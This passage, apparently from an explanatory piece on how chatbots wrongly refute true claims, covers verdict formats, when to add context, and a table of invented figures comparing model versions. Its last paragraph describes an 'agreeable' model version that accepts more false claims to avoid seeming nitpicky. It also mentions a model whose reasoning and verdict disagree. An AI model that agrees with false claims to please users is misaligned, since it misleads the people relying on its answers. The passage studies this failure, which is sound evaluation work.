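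This format can't repair a wrong verdict, but it can make one easier to spot. Anyone who knows that Heard Island isn't part of the mainland can see that "No, Kosciuszko isn't the highest mountain on the mainland, because Mawson Peak on Heard Island is higher" contradicts itself, while "Actually, Mawson Peak is higher" contains no visible contradiction. Format alone isn't reliable, though. In the Labor Day case, the model had separate places for its reasoning and its verdict and still filled them in inconsistently.

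If a chatbot adds a list of related exceptions to every true claim, users will probably feel corrected even when the answer begins with "yes". It should therefore add context mainly to claims that would otherwise mislead, like the mayor's claim about burglaries.

### Comparing the model before and after

A developer can check any of these changes with the families of four claims about moons or electricity. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of each kind of claim that a model refutes.

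| Version | True traps | True controls | False traps | False controls | Dropping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 20 | 65 | 95 | 40% |
| After a change that makes it more agreeable | 30 | 5 | 50 | 75 | 36% |
| After a change that makes it read better | 26 | 20 | 89 | 95 | 8% |

Both changes cut false corrections of the true traps by nearly half. The agreeable model does so mainly by accepting more claims of every kind, including a quarter of the ordinary false ones, and it misses qualifiers almost as often as before. A developer who looked only at complaints about nitpicking would struggle to tell the two changes apart.
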